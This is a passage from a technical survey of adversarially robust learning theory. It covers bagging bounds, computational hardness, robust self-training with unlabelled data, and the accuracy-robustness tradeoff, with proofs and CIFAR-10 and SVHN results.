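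Montasser's learner trains each RERM on a bootstrap sample drawn with replacement from an initial portion of the data. In the realizable setting, the vote's robust error is of order (v + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α examples. In the agnostic setting, the bound has an extra factor of log²n.

Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same realizable bound by a different proof, and removed the extra logarithms in the agnostic setting:

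| Setting | Examples needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Realizable | (v + log(1/δ))/α |
| Agnostic | (v + log(1/δ))/α² |

Both bounds match the best possible bounds for ordinary learning. No bound that holds for all perturbation sets could be lower, because when U(x) = {x} the adversary can't change the input, so robust learning is the same as ordinary learning.

### The leave-one-out proof

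Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability ½ and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. In its exact form, it runs RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictors.

Take n examples that some member of the class classifies without robust errors. Remove one example, let the RERMs from all subsets of the others vote, and check the vote on every perturbation of the removed example. Repeat this for each example in turn, and let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that q is at most 60v, however large n is:

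1. For each failure i, choose a perturbation zᵢ of the removed input xᵢ at which the vote is wrong.
2. At least half of the subsets that omit example i must give a RERM that is wrong at zᵢ. Half of all subsets omit i, so at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets give a RERM that is wrong at zᵢ.
3. This is true for each of the q points, so on average a RERM is wrong at q/4 or more of them. At least 1/16 of the subsets must then give RERMs that are wrong at q/5 or more points. With any smaller share, the average would fall below q/4.
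4. Record which of the q points each RERM gets wrong. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v such patterns on q fixed points when q ≥ v, where e ≈ 2.718. So at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) different subsets.
5. A RERM that trained on example i is right on every perturbation of it, including zᵢ. All the subsets behind this one pattern must therefore omit every example that the pattern marks as wrong. There are at least q/5 of those, so at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets qualify.
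6. Steps 4 and 5 together give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q, so q cannot be much larger than v. With v = 1 and q = 60, for example, the inequality would require 4,096 ≤ 2,610.

A new example is statistically no different from a removed one, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n. The size and shape of the perturbation set do not affect this bound, because the count depends on the adversary only through q fixed points. The proof needs the vote in step 2 because a single RERM can be wrong at a point where almost no other RERM is, which would leave too few wrong subsets for the counting argument.

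To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply the method to the first t examples for many values of t and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

In the agnostic setting, step 5 breaks down because a RERM may be wrong on an example it trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of RERMs that vote for each label, without rounding it at ½, and choose the cut-off on held-out examples. If R is the lowest robust error in the class, the result has a robust error of at most

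R + C(√(RB) + B), where B = (v + log(1/δ))/n

and C is a constant. When R is close to zero, this is nearly as good as the realizable bound.

These bounds describe the order of growth and are a poor guide to actual sample sizes. The bound 60v/n falls to 1% only when n reaches 6,000v. A network that can fit every possible labelling of its training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

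For a particular class and perturbation set, learning can also take far fewer examples than the bound. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an adversary who can turn any input into any other. The only classifiers worth considering then give every input the same label, and one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension.

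For some classes, a proper learner can replace the majority vote with a single classifier from the class. Suppose there is a number k such that, for every finite collection of classifiers in the class, some classifier in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that a proper learner then needs on the order of (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples. The class from 2019 has no such k, because it contains collections in which an arbitrarily small fraction of the classifiers err at any one point, yet every classifier in the class errs somewhere.

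### How this fits with the Gaussian result

For two Gaussian classes, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d. This gap is consistent with the theorem that robustness needs no extra data, because that theorem concerns the worst case. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension v = d + 1, so the worst-case bound for a fixed target error is of order d for both kinds of learning. Both need fewer examples on the Gaussian data because these data are easier than the worst case, especially for ordinary learning.

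In the earlier worked example at d = 100,000,000, robust learning needs about a hundred examples, far below the worst-case bound of order 100 million. Bubeck and colleagues had already found an upper bound of order d for this family in 2018. The hard cases come from about 2^d possible distributions, so RERM over a list of 2^d candidates needs a number of examples proportional to d.

For data whose classes are barely separated, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a d/n lower bound on robust error, which matches the rate of the new theorem's upper bound for linear classifiers.

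### How many times the learner must run RERM

Voting over a random sample of the subsets is enough, since voting over all 2^n is infeasible. A few randomly chosen RERMs can estimate the share of wrong votes at one point. But the estimate has to be accurate at every perturbation at once, and the number of RERMs this takes grows with the dual VC dimension v*. Montasser's learner uses on the order of v* + log(1/δ) RERM runs, which can be done in parallel.

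Ordinary learning needs far fewer runs. According to results that Montasser cites, a majority vote over three runs of ordinary empirical risk minimization is enough for an optimal learner. Montasser's lower bound rules out a similar guarantee for robust learning if the learner can access the class only through RERM. For some classes, any such learner that uses fewer than v* runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least ⅓.

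With v = 1, v* can be 3, so two runs may not be enough. Suppose RERM has returned classifiers f₁ and f₂, and the robust classifier f* is one of a huge number that it has not returned. In Montasser's class, there is then a pair of inputs, a and b, with these labels:

| Classifier | Label of a | Label of b |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| f* and all others | +1 | −1 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes a from b, so no combination of them can either, even though a and b have different correct labels. The construction contains many shuffled copies of such pairs, and a test input usually comes from a copy absent from the training data. The learner then cannot tell which input is a and which is b, so it is wrong about half the time. A pair like this exists for any set of fewer than v* returned classifiers.

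A class with VC dimension v = 20 can have a dual VC dimension v* of just over two million. For linear classifiers, v* is about v, and for feed-forward networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in v, so the exponential growth may be confined to unusual classes.

### When robust learning itself is intractable

Bagging also requires that the learner can run RERM. Montasser notes that robust learning in the realizable setting is efficient if RERM is efficient and v* is moderate. But for some tasks, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier from a modest number of examples, even though they contain enough information to do so.

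Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is hard to learn robustly with statistical queries, even though it does not require many examples. A statistical-query learner never sees individual examples, only averages over the distribution, reported with a small error. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent can work this way, but nearest-neighbour methods cannot. In the task, a simple linear classifier has low error on unperturbed inputs, and a number of examples polynomial in d is enough for robust learning even against large perturbations. Yet any statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust, even to small perturbations, because the useful signal lies in a few unknown directions where each class has almost the same averages as Gaussian noise.

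Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all efficient learners under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. In the task they constructed, inputs of class 0 are a 0 followed by generator output, and inputs of class 1 are a 1 followed by random bits. The first bit equals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. An adversary who always sets that bit to 0 forces the classifier to distinguish generator output from random bits. A secret key makes this easy, so a robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find it.

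Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the efficient version of that classifier can handle only a constant number of altered bits. They used error-correcting codes to construct tasks where an efficient classifier can tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits but is infeasible to learn. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, which is the weakest assumption that cryptography can be based on. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use.

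These tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that natural ones resemble them. They proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn yields a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They argued that it would be very surprising if photographs of everyday objects turned out to be a source of cryptography, and suggested that efficient robust learning algorithms for natural tasks may exist but have not yet been found. The converse uses a strict definition of "infeasible", in which one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. Natural tasks could be hard in a weaker sense that the result does not cover.

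### Weaker requirements

Tolerant robust learning is an easier version of the problem. The adversary at test time has radius r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in the class does against an adversary with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. Earlier sample complexity bounds for this setting grew with the input dimension and with 1/γ. Montasser's theorem removes both dependences and holds even at γ = 0, so tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case.

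Tolerance can still allow simpler learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite work showing that a variant of RERM succeeds under some geometric conditions, and that "almost proper" learners can succeed more generally. Fully proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1, even with tolerance.

Another option, called probabilistic robustness, is to require the classifier to be right on most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops this idea as a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance. It would remove the obstacle in the class from 2019, whose classifiers err only at isolated points that a random perturbation almost never hits. That makes learning easier, but an adversary who searches for those points will still find them.

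### Bagging with adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is an approximation of RERM, so the theorems suggest adversarially training many networks on random subsets of the data and letting them vote. No published study appears to have tried this. Hanneke and Shaeiri pose as an open question whether such a vote would improve robust accuracy on new data or reduce robust overfitting, in which test robustness declines as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter found robust overfitting on several image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

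The closest experiment is not very encouraging. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared two pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, averaging the predictions within each pair. They trained one pair separately, from different random starting weights, and the other jointly, attacking the averaged prediction at every step. They concluded that the gain in robustness came from the joint training and not from combining networks that were already robust. But both networks in the separate pair trained on the same images, and two networks are too few to test a majority vote.

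Other ensemble methods differ more from bagging. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a form of boosting to build ensembles more robust than large single networks. *MEAT* (2024) reduced robust overfitting by taking a median over network weights, which produces one network and involves no vote.

Bagging would help only if networks trained on different subsets tend to fail at different perturbations. Adversarial images often fool several networks at once, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the networks make. The theorems rule out frequent shared errors only when n is much larger than v, which is rarely true of large networks. Each network would also train on only half to two-thirds of the distinct training images, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already seems to have too little data.

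## Replacing labels with unlabelled data

The sample sizes given so far assume that every training example has a label. Labels are often the expensive part, since a program can collect photographs from the web but people have to label them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that most of the extra examples needed for robust learning don't need to be labelled. Two other groups independently reached the same conclusion that year: Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*.

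### Accuracy and stability

A classifier can make a robust error in two ways. It may be wrong about x itself, or it may be right about x and wrong about some perturbed version of it. Therefore

robust error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x) ].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called the second term the boundary error, because it counts correctly classified inputs that lie within the adversary's reach of the decision boundary. This term still contains the label y. Replacing it with the probability that the prediction changes at all gives an upper bound:

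robust error ≤ Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in U(x) ].

The first term measures accuracy and needs labels, while the second measures stability and can be estimated from inputs alone. The bound overestimates the robust error only because it double-counts inputs that the classifier both gets wrong and is unstable on, so the excess is at most the standard error. A learner has to control both terms, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but can still be inaccurate.

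On CIFAR-10, the stability part is the larger problem. Mądry and colleagues' network had a standard error of about 13% and a robust error of about 54%, so boundary error accounted for about 41 of the 54 percentage points.

Zhai and colleagues proved a version of the bound for a finite training set. In this version, the accuracy part needs as many labels as ordinary learning does. But the stability part is still an average over the whole input distribution, so the theorem does not give the number of unlabelled inputs a learner needs.

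### Robust self-training

Carmon's group used the split in a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled examples.
2. Use this network to label the extra inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network robustly on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together, with a weight that sets how much the pseudo-labelled ones count.

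The first network is never attacked, so ordinary training suits it best. On CIFAR-10 it reached 96% standard accuracy, several points higher than robustly trained networks at the time. For step 3, Carmon and colleagues used TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at x. The penalty is proportional to the largest change in the predicted probabilities that an attack can find within U(x).

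Uesato and colleagues used nearly the same method, and their best version combines fixed pseudo-labels with a stability penalty. Zhai's group instead took new pseudo-labels from the current network at every training step. Fixed labels seem to work better. When Carmon's group applied only the stability penalty to the unlabelled images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.5%, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. They suggested that a robustly trained network is never accurate enough on ordinary images for its own predictions to be good training targets.

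The attack used in training also has to be strong. In one of Zhai's experiments, training with seven PGD steps gave 33.5% robust accuracy, compared with 0.1% for a single step.

### Why a few labels are enough for two Gaussian classes

In the Gaussian model, x = yθ + σg, and one labelled example can be enough for a classifier with 1% standard error. Let that classifier assign a pseudo-label ŷ to each of m unlabelled inputs, and suppose a fraction p of these labels are wrong. A correct pseudo-label turns x into θ plus noise, and a wrong one turns it into −θ plus noise. The average of ŷx is therefore about

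(1 − 2p)θ + (σ/√m)g.

The pseudo-labels depend on the noise only along the first classifier's direction, and Carmon's group proved that this dependence does little harm in high dimensions.

Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal but don't change its direction. Rescaling a linear classifier doesn't change its decisions, so the learner can compensate by averaging out more noise. If a fraction p of the pseudo-labels is wrong, this takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many inputs as it would if all of them were correct. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong and nine times as many if a third are. If half are wrong, the signal vanishes and adding inputs doesn't help.

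In the earlier example with d = 10,000, a classifier trained on one labelled example had a standard error of 0.004% and a robust error of 53%. Its pseudo-labels are almost always right, so three unlabelled inputs are as good as three labelled ones and reduce the robust error to about 0.5%.

Uesato's group proved that one label and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%. Carmon's group covered noisier data, where the available labels guarantee only a standard error of at most one third. Their theorem requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding theorem for labelled data, but the number grows with d at the same rate. Both results are consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, because the total number of examples still grows like √d.

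The learner from Zhai's group first finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through the two class centres. It then uses a single label to decide which end is positive. This takes on the order of d unlabelled inputs, more than self-training needs.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For CIFAR-10, Carmon's group took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. They trained a network to tell the ten CIFAR-10 classes from everything else, removed near-copies of test images, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class. For SVHN, they used the dataset's extra training images and discarded the labels. The other experiments in the table used an existing training set with most of its labels hidden.

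| Experiment | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 54.1% | 62.5% | not available |
| Carmon, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Uesato, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
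| Zhai, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Zhai, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% |

All the CIFAR-10 results use ε = 8/255. On SVHN, Carmon's group used 4/255 and Uesato's used 0.01. The attacks also differ, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

In the Carmon and Uesato experiments where true labels were available, unlabelled images gave between 91% and 96% of the gain from labelled ones. Uesato's group reported more than 95% for their own two experiments, but that figure matches the ratio of the final accuracies, not of the gains. Zhai's method recovered only 15% to 40% of the gain, possibly because it had no accurate first network to supply the labels.

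Standard accuracy also rose in both of Carmon's experiments, from 84.5% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.7% to 97.1% on SVHN. Ordinary self-training on the same CIFAR-10 images gave 96.4% standard accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only if the network also trains against an adversary.

With the 500,000 web images and only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, Carmon's networks matched the best robust accuracy then achieved with all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, they were about two percentage points short. These counts somewhat understate the number of labels used, because the network that selected the web images had trained on all 50,000.

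The gain from unlabelled data depends on the attack used to measure it. Uesato's group added 200,000 web images to CIFAR-10 and compared the result with a TRADES network of the same size. Under a 20-step attack, their network had a robust accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 57.1% for TRADES. Under the stronger MultiTargeted attack, the figures were 53.4% and 52.6%. A network about three times as deep reached 56.3% under that attack. The smaller networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images, so with this much data their size was limiting their accuracy.

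Unlabelled images also improved certified accuracy, which does not depend on the choice of attack. Carmon's group trained networks on images with random noise and classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies, a procedure whose robustness can be proved. Adding the unlabelled images raised the accuracy they could guarantee on CIFAR-10 against every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

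### How few labels robust learning can need

The Gaussian result covers one family of distributions. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) asked how many labels a learner needs when the data can come from any distribution in the realizable setting. The number depends on VC_U, a variant of the VC dimension. VC_U is the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each input's perturbation set.

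VC_U is never larger than v and can be far smaller. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs of length at most 1, with an ℓ2 adversary of radius γ, VC_U is about 1/γ², whereas v is d + 1. With γ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, VC_U is about 100 and v is 10,001.

Their learner has the same structure as robust self-training:

1. Treat each classifier in the class as wrong on any input whose perturbation set it splits between two labels. This reduces the VC dimension of the class from v to VC_U.
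2. Use the labelled examples to learn a predictor with standard error at most α/3. This takes about VC_U/α labels, up to logarithmic factors.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with this predictor.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the result.

The final robust error is at most α. Some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the true labels, so its robust error on the pseudo-labels is at most α/3. The robust learner's error on the pseudo-labels is at most α/3 higher than that, and measuring error against the true labels instead adds at most another α/3.

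Any learner needs at least about VC_U/α labels, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Step 4 uses as many unlabelled inputs as a robust learner would need labelled ones. With the 2026 learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri, that number is of order (v + log(1/δ))/α.

That newer learner also makes the saving in labels smaller than it first appeared. In 2022, even a simple version of the method that used about v labels improved exponentially on the known bounds for fully labelled robust learning. Those bounds are now also proportional to v, so the remaining saving is the difference between v and VC_U.

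In ordinary learning, unlabelled data do not generally reduce the number of labels needed. According to *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025), they usually help only if the inputs carry some information about the labels, for instance by forming clusters. In robust learning, by contrast, every unlabelled input gives the learner a region where the label should not change.

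Unlabelled data do not remove the need for improper learners. Attias and colleagues proved that, for some classes of finite VC dimension, every proper learner can fail however many labelled and unlabelled examples it has. But a proper learner succeeds if it knows exactly which inputs can occur. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes other settings where unlabelled data make proper robust learning possible.

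Unlabelled data helps less in the agnostic setting. If the best classifier in the class has robust error R, the method guarantees robust error of at most 3R + α with about VC_U/α² labels. The factor is three because mistakes by the predictor that labels the unlabelled data count twice, once when the robust learner trains on them and again when its error is measured against the true labels. Getting down to R + α can take arbitrarily many more labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With a number of labels proportional to VC_U, no method can guarantee a factor below 1.5 for every class, and the best factor between 1.5 and 3 is an open question.

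### Wrong pseudo-labels

Uesato's group tested how many wrong pseudo-labels the method can tolerate on CIFAR-10, using 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled images. When they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% were wrong. With 50% wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best result without unlabelled images. A 50% error rate is less serious with ten classes than with two, because each wrong class receives only about 6% of the labels and the correct one is still by far the most common.

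Errors in real pseudo-labels are more systematic, since a network tends to repeat the same confusions. To imitate such errors, the group trained the first network on fewer images, which gave error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy was steady up to an error rate of 23%, and even at 48% the unlabelled images raised it by 6.3 points. Standard accuracy under ordinary training was much more sensitive, falling by about 0.8 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels.

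The group's explanation is that the network can still learn from a mislabelled image to keep its prediction constant around that image. But it cannot learn the right answer from the wrong label. If the first network consistently labels one kind of deer as a horse, the second will probably learn the same mistake and make it even when the image is perturbed.

### Inputs from a different distribution

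Irrelevant inputs weaken the training signal in much the same way as wrong labels. Carmon's group analysed a Gaussian model in which only a fraction ρ of the unlabelled inputs come from the two classes and the rest are noise. Self-training then needs 1/ρ² times as many unlabelled inputs in total, or four times as many if half are relevant and a hundred times as many if a tenth are. They proved that this growth is unavoidable for self-training.

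They also mixed random web images into their 500,000 selected ones. With adversarial training, an 80% relevant set did about as well as the original, a half-relevant set still gave a noticeable gain, and an entirely irrelevant set gave almost none. The noise-based method for certified accuracy was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and did worse than with no extra data when 20% or less of the set was relevant.

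Relevant images can also differ from the original data in subtler ways. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a generalized Gaussian model in which the class centres of the unlabelled data have moved. Self-training still works with the same number of inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, if neither centre has moved by more than a certain fraction (at most a quarter) of the distance between the new centres. Larger shifts can reduce robustness, although in some settings shifted data do better than data from the original distribution. Deng and colleagues also gathered 500,000 images within hours by typing a few keywords into a search engine, and these images substantially improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

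The usual problem with real images is that relevant ones run out. In the experiment by Uesato's group with 4,000 labels, 32,000 unlabelled images gave robust accuracy of 54.1% when they came from CIFAR-10 and 48.6% when they came from the web. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, going from 200,000 to 500,000 web images lowered robust accuracy from 62.2% to 58.0% and standard accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%. The group blamed the larger share of unrelated images in the bigger set. Filtering by a network's confidence is an imperfect remedy because confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, as *C-Score* (2026) points out for ordinary semi-supervised learning.

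A different selection of web images gave the opposite result in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), where going from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points. A smaller set can also save computation. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) uses clustering to select a small fraction of the unlabelled images, such as 10% or 20%. In one comparison, training on the reduced set reached its peak robust accuracy after 75 passes through the data, while training on the full set took up to 400. Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels made a negligible difference.

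## A distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Extra examples, labelled or not, help a learner find a robust classifier if one exists. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and the only difficulty is learning it. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both. High accuracy on it requires using evidence that the adversary can reverse, so every highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy, however much data it was trained on.

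### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label with 51.2% accuracy. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

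An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. No single feature looks unusual, because each one already varies by about 1. The same adversary cannot change the sign of x₁, so the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

The most accurate classifier possible combines both kinds of feature and has a standard accuracy of 99.95%. The weak features still dominate its decisions, and its robust accuracy is below 1%.

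Ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. A weak feature helps a linear classifier under attack only if η is larger than ε, but ordinary training does not depend on ε. Tsipras and colleagues proved a version of this for the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier, with unlimited data and slightly stronger weak features (η at least 4/√d). With ordinary training, the classifier has more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it puts no weight on the weak features, and its standard and robust accuracy are both p.

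A similar cut-off appeared in an experiment with linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. Ordinary training on only the few most correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training on all pixels.

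### The theorem and its proof

Let δ now stand for standard error. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the classifier based on x₁ reaches.

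The proof considers one simple attack:

1. The adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features of a positive example then have exactly the distribution of a negative example's, and vice versa.
2. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs whose x₁ matches the label, and b its error rate on those whose x₁ is misleading. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)b.
3. An attacked example with label y and a matching x₁ looks exactly like an unperturbed example with label −y and a misleading x₁. The classifier gets the attacked example right precisely when it would get the unperturbed one wrong, which happens at rate b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a misleading x₁ right at rate a.
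4. Its accuracy under attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error in step 2.

The argument does not use a training set, so the limit holds even for a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution, as if from infinite data. The argument also does not restrict the type of classifier, so the result applies equally to deep networks, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe it as a result about linear classifiers.

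The limit is also nearly exact between its two ends. A classifier that uses either x₁ or the average of the weak features, chosen by a coin flip for each input, has a standard error of 2.6% and a robust accuracy of 47.6%, just below the limit of 48.8%. On this distribution, giving up one percentage point of standard accuracy can raise robust accuracy by as much as 19 points.

### What the theorem assumes

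Together, the weak features are better evidence about the label than x₁, so a classifier that uses them is not making a mistake or exploiting an accident of the training set. The theorem assumes that the adversary's radius ε is large enough to destroy this evidence. At ε = η the adversary can erase it, and at ε = 2η it can make the weak features point just as strongly to the wrong label.

The conflict depends heavily on the radius:

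| ε | Robust accuracy, average of weak features | Robust accuracy, x₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

When ε is below about 0.013, averaging is better than x₁ for both accuracy and robustness. The theorem does not show whether images contain evidence that an adversary can erase at the usual radii, which is an empirical question.

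Morris and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of the most robust and most accurate classifiers for small radii ε, allowing classifiers of any shape. They proved that, within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it may have corners. They assume that the two classes have continuous densities that cross at a definite rate at the boundary. The classes are then almost equally likely close to the boundary, so moving the boundary by a small distance t adds only about t² to the standard error.

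This result is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the radius ε shrink, whereas Tsipras and colleagues use a radius of at least 2η, where η is the strength of the weak features. That radius can be very small in high dimension, because η only has to be about 3/√d for averaging to work. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, or 10^15 for ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

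### Small and large training sets

Adversarial training can be seen as a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. On that view, it should improve standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training networks with and without an adversary on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs from ImageNet.

Adversarial training helped only when training images were few. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew, and eventually became a loss. The pattern was similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries. The proposed explanation is that learning to ignore small changes keeps a network from fitting noise when data are scarce, but with plentiful data it stops the network from using weak features it could have learned to use reliably.

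On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the loss grew with the ℓ∞ radius:

| Radius | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Ordinary training gave robust accuracy of at most 1% at these radii. On MNIST, standard accuracy fell much less, from 99.3% to 97.4% at ε = 0.3, and did not fall at ε = 0.1. Training on equal numbers of perturbed and unperturbed images changed the balance between standard and robust accuracy but did not remove the tradeoff. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised standard accuracy to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

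These results fit the theorem's explanation but don't establish it. CIFAR-10's full training set has only 50,000 images, so a drop in accuracy there could also occur because there are too few images for robust learning.

### An exact curve for linear regression

In some simple models, the whole tradeoff can be calculated. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies predicting a number y = θ₀·x + noise. The entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, the noise has variance σ², and an ℓ2 adversary may move x by up to ε. "Error" here means average squared error.

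For a predictor with weights θ, the standard error is

s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The adversary can push any prediction further from the truth by ε‖θ‖, so the robust error is

s² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖².

The first formula favours θ = θ₀ and the second also favours small weights. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the best compromises are the true weights multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. With ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

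| Share of the true weights kept | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The first step, shrinking the weights by a fifth, raises standard error by only 4% and lowers robust error by about 10%, because standard error is flat near its minimum and robust error is not flat there. The last step lowers robust error by almost nothing. No linear predictor can be below this curve, even with unlimited data.

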